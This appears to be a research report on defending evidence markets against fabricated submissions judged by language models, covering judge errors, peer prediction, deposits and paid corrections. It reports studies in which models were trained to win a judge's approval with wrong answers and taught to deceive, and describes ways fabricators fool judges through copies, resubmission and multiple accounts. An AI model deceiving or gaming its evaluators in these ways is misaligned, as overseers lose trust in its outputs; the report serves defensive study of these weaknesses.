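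Whether checking is easier depends on the kind of evidence. Everything needed to check a mathematical proof is on the page, but checking the tumour result means repeating the experiment, which takes far more work than typing a false number.

### How judges respond to fabricated evidence

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 4,800 false claims about health, sport, technology and other subjects. Each model rated how strongly it believed each claim on a scale from 1 to 5, first without evidence and then with fabricated evidence written by GPT-4.1. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91. The average increase across the models was 93.0%, which is the relative change in the rating, not the share of fakes the models accepted. A single fabricated item raised GPT-5's rating by 85.4%.

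Hossain and colleagues expect judges to make fewer errors as models improve, but two comparisons by Wan and colleagues suggest the opposite. Qwen2.5-72B rated the false claims 4.8% higher on average than the smaller Qwen2.5-32B did. Qwen-turbo rated them 23.1% higher on average with step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off. Its ratings for the subtlest claims were 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Two comparisons within one family of models don't establish a trend, and GPT-5 was the newest model in the test.

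Experts in the relevant subjects also had trouble with this evidence, judging 89.5% of it credible. A careful reader who sees credible evidence and can't check it should become more confident, so a higher rating is not in itself a mistake, but it becomes a problem when an operator pays for the change.

Testing whether a judge can tell true reports from false ones requires showing it both. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) did this with claims about people who don't exist, so that the judge had no knowledge to draw on. The experiment treated some claims as true and others as lies. Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the lies. The table shows the share of lies each judge accepted after reading invented news reports.

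| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that all come from one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The judges accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. The number and wording of the reports they saw made a large difference to their verdicts.

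Relevant knowledge didn't help the judges much either. Metales and colleagues also tested lies that contradicted well-known facts, and legitimate updates to those facts. When three differently worded reports supported each claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of the lies and 41% of the updates. The figures were 25% and 28% for phi4, and 51% and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because of their knowledge, the judges rejected many of the updates along with the lies. In a market, this would penalise contributors who discover that a widely believed fact is no longer true.

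Part of the problem is that these judges had to answer true or false. When Metales and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the lies backed by one report and answered "unsure" for the other 89%. It still accepted every lie backed by three differently worded reports. An operator should let the judge leave an item undecided, although a fabricator can get around this by submitting more reports.

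### Repeated and irrelevant text

Under the divergence score, a copy earns nothing only if the judge ignores it. In the table, three identical reports persuaded phi4 far more often than one did, and adding a note that they shared a source made no significant difference. The note did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model then rejected all the true claims as well. With one unlabelled report, it had accepted 64% of lies, so the note acted as a warning and did not simply make it count the three copies as one.

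These experiments are less directly relevant to the accept-or-reject screen because Metales and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, while an operator would explicitly ask the judge whether an item repeats the record.

Removing copies before the judge sees them worked better than labelling them. A program that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited news stories, but none of the 600 versions rewritten by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore measured what share of the names, figures and quotations in a later report were missing from the earlier one, and treated the later report as a copy if the share was below 40%. This test caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4, or 74% when phi4 had added invented details, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

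They then inserted claims into real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. It accepted 14% of the false claims spread through rewritten articles, down from 67%, and 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

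The test caught only 17% of articles in which journalists had worked from a shared source and added material of their own. It would therefore usually miss the second journalist who interviews the same chemist. It also did not catch two sources that agreed on a lie and reported it separately, which one person could do with two accounts.

Comparing meanings doesn't solve this, because standard measures rated independent reports of an event almost as similar to the original report as rewrites of it. A filter for similar meaning might therefore throw out the second laboratory's result along with the copies.

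Judges also make mistakes with irrelevant text, which should be the easiest kind of junk to reject. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and supplied only passages written for other claims. A judge with nine billion parameters should have declined to rule on any of them, but it gave verdicts on 43, or about one in seven (own arithmetic). An arrangement in which one model proposed findings and another audited them still gave 38 verdicts, a difference that could be due to chance. The best version of this arrangement gave 25, or about one in twelve (own arithmetic).

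### False answers to questions the judge can solve

An evidence market that compares models needs a judge that can detect false answer keys. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a similar task using primary-school arithmetic problems. The judge, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, was given each problem with a proposed answer but no reference answer. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers, even though it could solve 93% of the problems itself.

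Zhou then trained the answer-writing model to win the judge's approval. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose to 91%, while the share of answers that were right stayed at about 20%. Zhou attributes this to judges assessing how plausible a proposed answer looks. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a smaller sample. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%.

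The most promising remedy for false keys is for the operator to hide the contributor's key, have the judge answer the question, and compare the two answers. But the judge has to be good at the task. In a programming test, the weakest judge did worse when it answered first, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

The judge will often give wrong answers to questions that divide other models. If it gets 60% of them right, this rule rejects 40% of honest keys. The rule also accepts up to 40% of false keys, by Zhou's bound, if the fabricator can guess the judge's mistakes (own arithmetic). The rule doesn't apply to the tumour experiment, since the judge cannot work out what happened in a laboratory.

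Fabricators who can resubmit rejected items free of charge can also keep changing an item until the model approves it. In the programming test, Zhou generated up to 16 solutions to each problem and kept one that the judge approved. The judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one solution per problem and by 59 with 16, though the chosen programs were hardly any better.

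The share of false submissions matters as much as the judge's error rate. At curl in 2025, fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. Suppose an evidence market receives 1,000 submissions, 50 of them genuine, and its judge accepts 90% of the genuine items and 5% of the rest. It would admit 45 genuine items and about 48 worthless ones (own arithmetic). Most of the judges that Zhou and Metales and colleagues tested made far more errors than that without an aid. Llama 3.2 came close when it saw one report, accepting 6% of the lies, but it accepted 71% when it saw three identical copies. Hossain and colleagues propose using a frontier model, and none of the tested judges is one today, so the measured rates point to a risk in the method but can't be used to forecast how a particular market would perform.

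### Several judges

Requiring several models to agree still lets many wrong answers through. Zhou required unanimous approval from judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), and they passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. They also rejected about 36% of the correct ones (own calculation). Even if the judges had made their errors independently, about 47% of the wrong answers would have passed, because each judge accepted so many of them on its own. When Zhou trained the answer-writing model to satisfy all three judges, they unanimously accepted 73% of its wrong answers.

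Wan and colleagues instead had the second model read each item of evidence first and warn the judge about the apparent intention behind it. These warnings lowered belief in false claims by an average of 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models. The most effective adviser was GPT-4.1, which had also written the fakes. With its warnings, GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the 1.94 it gave without evidence. In a market, honest contributors also want to persuade the judge, so warnings about their intentions could reduce the credit for genuine evidence.

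### Checking sources and provenance

An operator can look for support outside the submission. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested this on a language model that learned from a stream of claims. When a judge alone decided what the model should learn, 21 to 23 of every 1,000 learned claims were lies. The researchers then let claims backed by a source bypass the judge, and checked other claims against what the model already believed. Lies fell to between 5 and 9 per 1,000, all of which had come through the judge, and the model learned more than twice as many legitimate updates. This is encouraging for a market if the operator chooses which sources count, but the source check adds little if contributors can supply both the claim and the website that confirms it.

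Gaps in a trusted source can mislead a language-model judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four judges a publisher's record of replaced documents and asked them whether cited documents were still in force. With a complete record, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, without the record. They apparently took a missing entry to mean that the document had not been replaced. When the researchers labelled the record as incomplete, three of the four judges returned most of the way to their performance without it, and their false alarms returned too.

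Metales and colleagues added provenance, or information about where an item came from, in a table showing that three copied reports all came from one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of lies fell from 76% to 1%, Flash's from 100% to 49% and Llama 3.2's from 71% to 42%, while the table had no effect on phi4. Attributing the reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC did not make any judge more likely to accept them, so a fabricator wouldn't have gained by using those names.

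The experimenters typed these labels into the prompt, and a fabricator could type false ones. A digital signature is harder to fake, and it lets anyone verify that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If The Times of Israel had signed its journalists' emails, a missing signature would have raised doubts about the email forged in Fabian's name. A signature would not have exposed the false advance on the Myrnohrad map, because that edit was made inside the institute's own system. A laboratory can also sign results it made up. Metales and colleagues did not test signatures. Requiring signatures would exclude most leaked documents and many private contributors.

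### Reproducing results and auditing by hand

Running a check is more reliable than asking a judge to predict its result. In Zhou's programming test, three judges read programs that had failed their tests. The judge that shared its model with the program writer accepted 45% of them, Gemma accepted 60%, and a larger Qwen model accepted 26%. Requiring all three to agree still let 16% through. Running the tests would have caught every one, because the programs were classed as wrong for failing those tests.

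*ProofPatch* (2026) tested a language model on mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model judged whether 1,487 translations were faithful to the originals and was right 84.5% of the time. Letting the computer's checks overrule the model changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better, and raised the accuracy to 84.7%. The checks were much more reliable than the model when they found a problem, but they seldom found one. On 143 graduate-level statements, they flagged eight as unfaithful and were right about seven, while the model flagged 78 and was right about 40.

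An evidence market could reserve paid reproduction for cases where a mistake would have serious consequences. Rerunning every laboratory experiment would cost more than the evidence is worth, but checking a sample might deter people from inventing results if those caught faced a penalty.

Human audits have similar limits. If a fabricator has placed 30 fakes in the record and staff examine a random 5% of accepted items, they have a 79% chance of picking at least one fake. If they only read the text, and recognise a fake as rarely as the experts did in Wan and colleagues' test, the chance of catching the fabricator is about 15% (own arithmetic). Audits are therefore much more useful if the auditor contacts the supposed author, requests the raw data or repeats a calculation.

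*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) points out that a language model judge can write a persuasive explanation that cites features of the text which played no part in its verdict. An auditor who checks whether the explanation sounds reasonable may therefore learn little about why the judge accepted the item.

### The cost of judging a flood

Screening also has to be affordable. The judge must read each submission at least once and needs the existing record to recognise what is new. Suppose the record holds 100 items of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and the operator pays $3 per million tokens the model reads. One judgment then costs about 15 cents. Rejecting 1,000 worthless items costs about $150, while sending them costs only $10 at one cent apiece. The $150 is more than twice the $69.31 that the sponsor of a two-outcome market with β = 100 could lose on payments. Three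 judges would cost $450. The arithmetic is our own, and the prices and lengths are assumptions.

The operator could reduce the cost by not processing an unchanged record from scratch each time, or by adding a first screen that reads only the question and the new item. At 500 tokens a reading, that screen would cost $1.50 for all 1,000 items. It could reject an off-topic submission, such as a question about the capital of Peru, but it couldn't recognise a copy without access to the record.

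Judging also takes time. Under the divergence score, an item's value depends on everything accepted before it, and Hossain and colleagues have the operator judge submissions in order of arrival. If each takes ten seconds, a contributor whose submission is behind 1,000 junk items waits nearly three hours for a verdict (own arithmetic).

Trading continues while evidence waits to be judged. Buyers pay the highest price that the unjudged evidence could justify and get refunds later. To set that price, the operator needs a ceiling on how much each unjudged item could add to R. The divergence has no natural maximum, so Hossain and colleagues suggest that the operator impose one.

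The table (own arithmetic) shows how a queue of junk affects someone who wants 100 "yes" shares in a 50/50 market. It assumes that β starts at 100 and equals 100/(1 + R), and that the ceiling is 0.5 per item.

| Items waiting | Lowest possible β | Price up front | Refund if the judge rejects them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $62.01 | $0 |
| 2 | 50 | $71.69 | $9.68 |
| 8 | 20 | $86.27 | $24.26 |
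| 18 | 10 | $93.07 | $31.06 |

Eighteen worthless items, which might cost 18 cents to produce, raise the upfront price by half. The price has a limit, because 100 shares never cost more than the $100 they might pay. But a trader with only $62.01 to spend could buy about 69 shares at the last of these prices instead of 100, and would move the market less. The refund eventually makes the price fair, but it comes too late to help the trader buy at the right moment.

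The surcharge falls on trades that make the odds more lopsided. According to the paper's Lemma 2, a lower β raises the cost of these trades and reduces the cost of trades that make the odds more even. The operator therefore charges people who push the odds back towards 50/50 as though the queue will add nothing, so junk doesn't raise their upfront price. A flood of junk mainly hinders people who have good reason to think the question is nearly settled. This could suit a fabricator, who earns more for each accepted item while the market remains uncertain.

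A lower ceiling per item would shrink the surcharge, but it would also cap the credit for an important discovery. A limit on waiting items per account would do little against a sender with multiple identities. A limit on the whole queue would protect buyers from large surcharges, but junk could fill it before an honest contributor arrived.

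## Peer reports and paid corrections as checks

A laboratory technician would know whether the tumour experiment on mice took place, and a competitor who had tried the same compound might have good reason to doubt its result. An operator could reach such people by paying several participants to check each submission, or by paying for information that corrects it.

### Paying checkers for matching reports

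Peer prediction pays a checker according to how her report compares with another checker's, so the operator doesn't need to know the right answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) traces the method to Miller and colleagues, who showed in 2005 that honest reporting can be an equilibrium even if nobody ever learns the truth.

A flat reward for agreement would not achieve this. Suppose checkers approve 80% of submissions. A checker who finds an item convincing thinks a colleague has an 85% chance of approving it, and one who finds it unconvincing still thinks the chance is 60%. If agreement paid $1, the unconvinced checker would earn an average of 60 cents by approving the item and 40 cents by rejecting it.

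Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, start from a rule called the 1/prior mechanism, which pays more for agreeing on the rarer verdict:

- If both checkers approve, each receives k × (1 − usual approval rate).
- If both reject, each receives k × usual approval rate.
- If they disagree, neither receives anything.

The operator chooses k to scale the payments. With k = $10, each checker earns $2 if both approve and $8 if both reject. The table shows a checker's average pay if her colleague reports honestly (own example and arithmetic).

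| Checker's opinion | If she approves | If she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | $1.70 | $1.20 |
| Unconvincing | $1.20 | $3.20 |

In both rows, a checker now earns the most by being honest, but only while the others are honest. If every checker rejected everything, each would earn $8 per item, and anyone who approved an item would earn nothing for it. When all are honest, they earn an average of $2 per item (own arithmetic). *Theorist Toolbox* notes that uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well as truthful ones.

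People do settle on equilibria in which they coordinate on false reports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a very simple version of the peer-prediction game. Peer prediction encouraged this coordination, and workers under it reported less truthfully than workers with no reward for honesty. Newer designs compare checkers across many tasks and need weaker assumptions.

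Even when peer prediction works, it rewards checkers for reporting their honest opinions, which can be wrong. Experts found most of the fabricated evidence in Wan and colleagues' study credible. If a fake convinces every checker, they can all honestly approve it and be paid.

The technician who knows that the experiment never happened expects 85% of her colleagues to find the report convincing, so she earns $1.70 on average by approving it and $1.20 by exposing it (own arithmetic). A yes-or-no report can't express everything she knows. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies a related problem, in which checkers have shades of opinion but can report only yes or no. For several well-known mechanisms, most of the equilibria found by assuming yes-or-no opinions disappear. The paper's own mechanism restores a larger number of stable equilibria,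 but it was not designed for a lone witness among people who have all been fooled.

The usual theory also assumes that checkers care only about payment and effort. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, defines a checker's utility as her pay minus the cost of her effort. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) relaxes part of this assumption. Its mechanisms keep honesty optimal for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, such as a checker who needs to reach a cut-off to keep her job. They don't cover a checker who would accept a lower score because she gains more elsewhere.

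### When checkers also trade

Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction for evidence markets because checkers could also be traders. Under resolution by evidence, a checker who already owns shares in one model has a reason to approve only the items that support it. Under either kind of resolution, a checker who hasn't traded yet has a reason to reject everything, because accepted evidence lowers β and leaves her less money to earn later.

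Suppose she plans to move the market from 50% to 80%. She expects to earn $19.27 with β = 100, but only $18.31 if the market first accepts an item that lowers β to 95. If her vote is decisive, approving the item costs her 96 cents. In the example above, honest approval earns her only 50 cents more than rejection, so she rejects the item. Doubling k to $20 would make honest approval the better choice, but two checkers would then receive $8 between them for judging an item whose contributor earns $3.47 (own arithmetic).

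She has also read the item, so if the market rejects it, she may be able to trade on its contents before others learn of them.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves that peer scores can discourage false reports in a process that unfolds over time, provided that introducing the scores does not change later behaviour or payoffs. This condition would fail if peer reports decided which evidence the market accepts, because they would then change β and therefore what later traders can earn.

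### What it costs to outbid a position

Freeman and colleagues asked whether an operator could pay people with a stake in the outcome enough to make them honest. In their market, a group of arbiters report whether the event happened after trading closes, and each share pays a dollar multiplied by the fraction of arbiters who said yes. With ten arbiters, one false report can change the value of a share by at most ten cents. If the majority decided the outcome, a single vote could sometimes change it by a dollar.

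Freeman and colleagues also adjust the 1/prior rule. In the example above, a checker who finds the item convincing earns 50 cents more by being honest than by lying, and one who doesn't earns $2 more. A small outside interest could therefore corrupt the first checker but not the second. The adjusted rule replaces the usual approval rate with the midpoint of the two checkers' expectations, here 72.5%. Either checker then earns $1.25 more by being honest (own arithmetic).

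In general, honesty earns an extra kδ/2, where δ is the difference between the two expectations (0.25 in the example). An arbiter who holds n shares, in a market with m arbiters, can gain up to n/m by lying. To keep her honest, the operator needs

k ≥ 2n / (mδ).

I derived this inequality from their definitions. Adding arbiters reduces the payment each one needs but doesn't change the total. The table shows that total when any arbiter might hold 100 shares and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. It also shows how much trading would be needed for a 2% fee on purchases to cover it (my arithmetic).

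| δ | Total pay for arbiters | Purchases needed at a 2% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $106 | $5,278 |
| 0.5 | $150 | $7,500 |
| 0.25 | $250 | $12,500 |
| 0.1 | $550 | $27,500 |

A clear question, such as who won a basketball series, has a δ near 1, because anyone who looks up the result expects others to find the same answer. A question about whether a candidate lied in a debate would have a much lower δ. Freeman and colleagues conclude that realistic fees can fund honest reporting if questions are clear enough and each agent accounts for a limited share of trading. Their analysis requires a cap on what an arbiter can spend in the market, because the possible gain from lying would otherwise have no limit.

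Hossain and colleagues cite the same work but are more pessimistic. They conclude that offsetting outside interests requires paying checkers more and charging traders higher fees, and could be very expensive. The two positions are compatible because Freeman and colleagues' arbiters settle one question after trading ends, while every item in an evidence market has to be judged.

In the earlier contest between models A and B, which closes at 100 clauses, one accepted fake raises B's chance by about 1.3 percentage points at τ = 0.1. That is worth $1.32 to a checker with 100 shares in B. Paying two checkers on each of 100 items enough to outweigh this gain would cost about $517, using the midpoint rule and the approval figures above. The sponsor's maximum loss on the market itself is $69.31 when β = 100 (own arithmetic, assuming that each vote decides whether the item gets in).

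### Keeping checkers out of the market

The operator could respond by hiring checkers who don't trade. If it could enforce the ban on trading, both of Hossain and colleagues' objections would be much weaker, and the payments would only have to cover the checkers' effort.

It is hard to enforce where accounts are anonymous. Freeman and colleagues assume that the operator can verify who the arbiters are but can't tell whether an arbiter placed a particular trade. They suggest assigning arbiters only after the market closes, so that nobody can buy shares in a market knowing that they will judge it. An evidence market can't easily wait that long, because the operator needs verdicts on the evidence to set β and to know when to close.

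The operator could instead draw a few checkers at random for each item from a large pool, and ban them from trading in that market until it closes. A fabricator would then need many accounts in the pool to have a good chance of judging their own fake. If the fabricator owns one account in ten, they will control both members of a random pair about 1% of the time (own arithmetic). The ban would still depend on identity checks, because a checker could trade through a friend.

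For some questions, the operator could also hide from checkers which side an item helps. A checker can assess a contract clause and its declared answer without knowing which model gave that answer. This wouldn't work for the drug market, where everyone can see that a successful test favours "yes".

Separation also leaves bribery possible. The journalist who was offered a cut of a bettor's winnings in the missile-strike dispute didn't need a position in the market to benefit. Separation may also leave few qualified checkers, because the people who know enough about contract law or tumour biology to spot a fake are also the people the market is meant to attract as traders and contributors.

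### Language models as the peers

Language models may be suitable checkers because they don't hold shares, but in a market that compares models, the checker's developer may have an interest in the result. Researchers have adapted peer prediction for language models in two ways.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked a model whether two responses came from the same source, instead of asking which was better. Their score is

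share of matching pairs recognised + share of unrelated pairs recognised − 1.

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect recognition scores 1. The score is a lower bound on a form of mutual information, which measures how much one response reveals about the other. The reasoning is that someone who distorts what they know can't add information about the source and will usually remove some.

They tested this on ten tasks in translation, summarisation and peer review, with about 30 response strategies for each task, including faithful work, minimal effort and deliberate manipulation. They measured how often a pair of faithful responses ranked above a pair containing a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. On the nine translation and summarisation tasks, the same-source question scored 0.70 to 0.77. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.54 to 0.68 when it was given the source and asked to judge quality. On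 peer reviews of scientific papers, which resemble contested evidence more closely, the same-source question scored only 0.54.

Robertson and Koyejo then altered the responses to one summarisation task by changing capital letters, imposing a standard format, adding padding or inserting a repeated pattern. The same-source ranking fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The quality judge fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, but it had started at 0.54 and had little room to fall. The raw same-source scores rose under all four alterations, although the smallest rise was within the margin of error. This is more worrying for anyone who pays by score, because a method can still rank honest work above dishonest work while overpaying for formatting tricks.

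None of these attacks involved several accounts agreeing on a false story. A same-source test looks weakest in that case, although two versions of one invented experiment do share a source.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used one model to predict another's answer. A small "expert" model estimates how likely the second answer is, reads the first, and estimates again. The first answer earns

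log(probability of the second answer after reading the first) − log(probability before).

Several models answer each question, and each model plays both roles with every other model. The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 domains and did not use the correct answers in scoring.

Researchers taught a model with eight billion parameters to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. The second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a conventional judge's ratings did worse, even with a judge of seven billion parameters. In a separate test of deception, conventional judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times.

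Small experts seem to do better because they can't answer the question themselves and so rely more on what they read, which means a misleading answer lowers its author's score more. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with correct answers, an expert with half a billion parameters gave a correlation of 0.19, but one with seven billion gave −0.16, so its higher scores tended to go to wrong answers. A conventional judge with seven billion parameters reached 0.24. An operator would need test questions with known answers to choose between them. Across groups of questions, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

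Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover individuals who deceive alone. In a limited test, the researchers also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants mostly still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceivers.

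Someone with multiple identities can supply half the group and coordinate more closely than models that only share an instruction to deceive. Suppose two of that person's accounts claim that a compound shrank tumours in 14 of 20 mice. If an expert gives that exact result a 1% chance before reading the first account's report and a 50% chance afterwards, the report scores 3.91. An honest laboratory's report of a weaker effect, which raises the chance of "14 of 20" only to 2%, scores 0.69 (own example).

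Both methods also need several parties to respond to the same question or document, whereas contributors to an evidence market often bring items that nobody else has. An operator could have several models assess one submission and score their assessments against each other, but the models would all be reading the same report, so they could agree and still be wrong if it was fabricated.

### True claims that mislead

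Unlike peer prediction, paying for corrections lets one person who knows about a problem explain it without needing anyone else to agree. It can also deal with evidence that is true but incomplete.

The buyer's inspection paradox makes information hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay. The Information Bazaar, an earlier proposal described by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, has a language model inspect the information for the buyer. The model reads the offers in full and shows her only those it decides to buy, so she never sees the rest.

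Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that inspection alone doesn't stop a seller from withholding context. A buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A seller has a claim that would raise her estimate to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. If the seller's pay depends on how valuable the information looks when the buyer reads it, he earns more by leaving out the context, as he would under the divergence score.

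If the buyer's forecast earns a logarithmic score worth $100 per unit, then after reading only the claim she thinks it has improved her expected score by $31.12. With the context, she would value the two together at $4.44, so the seller can charge seven times as much by withholding it. The chance given everything the seller knows is 20%, so acting on the claim alone lowers her expected score by $4.71 compared with keeping her original 10%, even before subtracting what she paid for the claim (own arithmetic).

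### Inspecting the offers with more offers

Their remedy is to let the buyer's model purchase information about the information on offer. The recursive inspection protocol works as follows:

1. The buyer describes her decision, and sellers offer relevant information at stated prices.
2. A language model reads these offers. Before choosing, it posts its own choice as a new decision, and sellers offer information that would help with it, such as missing context or a reason to doubt a claim.
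3. Another model reads the new offers and can ask for help in the same way, down to a depth fixed in advance.
4. The model at the deepest level chooses first, with every offer in view. Each model above it then chooses using the offers at its own level and above, plus whatever the deeper models bought.
5. The buyer makes her original decision using everything the models bought.

In the example, another seller could offer the missing context at step 2. If the claim cost $20, a model that had read the context would conclude that the buyer should refuse it, since the claim and context together are worth only $4.44 to her.

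Information purchased at lower levels has to reach the original buyer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a buyer choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. She learns that legumes are toxic and rice is unhealthy, and one level down a seller explains that boiling removes the toxins. She boils the legumes if that explanation reaches her, but eats rice if the models use it only to evaluate the first warning and then discard it.

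Before the buyer knows what sellers will offer, this protocol provably gives her an expected result at least as good as any other in the same class. In that class, each choice can use the offers visible at that stage and the information bought at deeper levels, but not information that a deeper model read and declined. This doesn't guarantee the best possible decision given everything on offer, or the cheapest purchases in hindsight, since she could have skipped the items that only helped her find the one that mattered.

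The proof also compares protocols given the same offers, so it doesn't show that sellers would respond with better information. It assumes that the buyer interprets every offer correctly. Sellers in the model can't simply state a false value. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead suggest treating a claim as a fact about what the seller said. An ideal buyer would then already know how often such statements are false. The judges that Metales and colleagues tested fell well short of this ideal.

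Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for the protocol and suggest using it for fact-checking, product inspections and prediction markets. But their results are theorems and counterexamples, and they don't measure how well the server handles fabricated evidence.

### Paying for corrections, and faking them

In the recursive protocol, the buyer pays for corrections. In an evidence market, the sponsor would presumably pay for them, and would need to make checking worthwhile even though most checks may find nothing. If an investigation costs $20 and 30% of items are fake, a checker who always detects fakes needs $66.67 for each one she exposes to break even, which is nearly all of the sponsor's $69.31. If only 5% are fake, she needs $400 (own arithmetic). Paying for confirmations as well would lower the reward needed for each exposure, but would encourage people to confirm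 items without checking them.

Traders might check some of the evidence at their own expense. In the earlier attack with 30 fakes, someone holding 100 shares in model A would gain about $71 on average from exposing the whole batch, but only $1.32 from exposing one fake (own arithmetic). The same trader would also profit from discrediting genuine evidence for model B, so the operator can't assume that corrections are any more honest than the original evidence.

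A fabricator can also produce both the fake and its correction. One account submits an invented laboratory report, and another earns the reward by explaining what is wrong with it. The McDaniel gang's staged robbery worked similarly. Checking the explanation more carefully wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the explanation would be true. A deposit on the original submission larger than the reward for the correction could make the scheme unprofitable.

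False corrections can also keep true evidence out of the record. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this problem in a related mechanism for training AI systems. Copies of a model take turns adding information, which can support or undermine what came before. When no copy has anything worthwhile to add, a human evaluator reviews the full exchange and rewards each contribution by how much it improved the decision. In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable-looking information that no later copy could profitably overturn, and the others stay silent.

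In their counterexample, a true claim would improve the decision by one unit, but a cheap refutation would reverse that improvement, and answering the refutation would cost 100 units. No copy would pay 100 units to defend a claim worth one, so the first copy never makes the claim. Similarly, a laboratory in an evidence market might withhold a genuine result if anyone could cheaply accuse it of inventing the data and only an expensive audit could clear it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss from such cases can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't proved it.

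They also warn against fixing the number of turns in the training mechanism, because a known set of participants could collude to raise their total reward. The possibility that a newcomer will expose them is supposed to prevent this. The recursive protocol for buyers, however, stops at a fixed depth, so nobody can sell a correction to the offers at the last level. A fabricator would therefore do best to place a false correction there.

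## Stakes and disputes

False evidence and false corrections are riskier to send if the sender can lose money. Hossain and colleagues suggest two ways to arrange this: a deposit on each submission, and a stake from anyone who challenges the judge's verdict.

### Deposits on submissions

Hossain and colleagues mention submission deposits only in a footnote, as one possible way to discourage dubious evidence, and leave them out of their model. Suppose the operator returns the deposit if the judge accepts the item and keeps it otherwise. A fake then earns, on average,

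chance of acceptance × reward − chance of rejection × deposit − cost of producing it.

This is negative whenever

deposit > (chance of acceptance × reward − cost) / chance of rejection.

If an item pays $3.47 and costs one cent to fake, and the judge accepts 20% of fakes, a deposit of $0.86 makes faking unprofitable. If the judge accepts 80%, the deposit has to be about $13.80. The table shows how these deposits affect an honest contributor who puts $1 of work into an item with a 90% chance of acceptance. Without a deposit, that contributor would make an average profit of $2.12. The calculations here and in the rest of this subsection are this report's own.

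| Share of fakes the judge accepts | Deposit needed to deter them | Honest contributor's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.86 | $2.03 |
| 50% | $3.45 | $1.77 |
| 80% | $13.81 | $0.74 |
| 90% | $31.09 | −$0.99 |

The honest contributor gives up once the deposit exceeds $21.19, and a deposit of that size is too small to deter fabricators if the judge accepts more than 86% of their fakes. Paying more for evidence would help as long as honest items pass more often than fakes. If they pass equally often, both groups lose their deposits equally often, but honest contributors have higher costs, so any deposit large enough to drive out the fabricators would drive out the honest contributors first. This could easily happen with evidence the judge can't check, as in Metales and colleagues' tests.

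A fabricator who owns shares is harder to deter. In the earlier contest between models A and B, one accepted fake added $1.32 to the value of 100 shares in B. If the judge accepts 80% of fakes, the deposit must rise to $19.10 to deter someone with 100 shares, and to $24.40 for someone with 200, which is more than the honest contributor would deposit.

Deposits also keep away people who refuse any chance of a loss, whom the basic payment rule was meant to attract. They might deter a contributor with a surprising but genuine result, who reasonably fears that the judge will disbelieve it. With a 60% chance of acceptance and a $13.81 deposit, she would lose $3.44 on average, not counting her work. Someone submitting ten items would have to tie up $138 until the verdicts arrived, which matters more to a student than to a company trying to promote its own model.

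Even a small deposit works well against random junk, though. A person who sends 1,000 worthless items to learn what the judge accepts, and has 990 of them rejected, would lose $851 with a deposit of $0.86 per item. Opening more accounts doesn't help, because the operator charges for each item. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl partly because handling payments takes work, but an evidence market already has to handle payments for shares.

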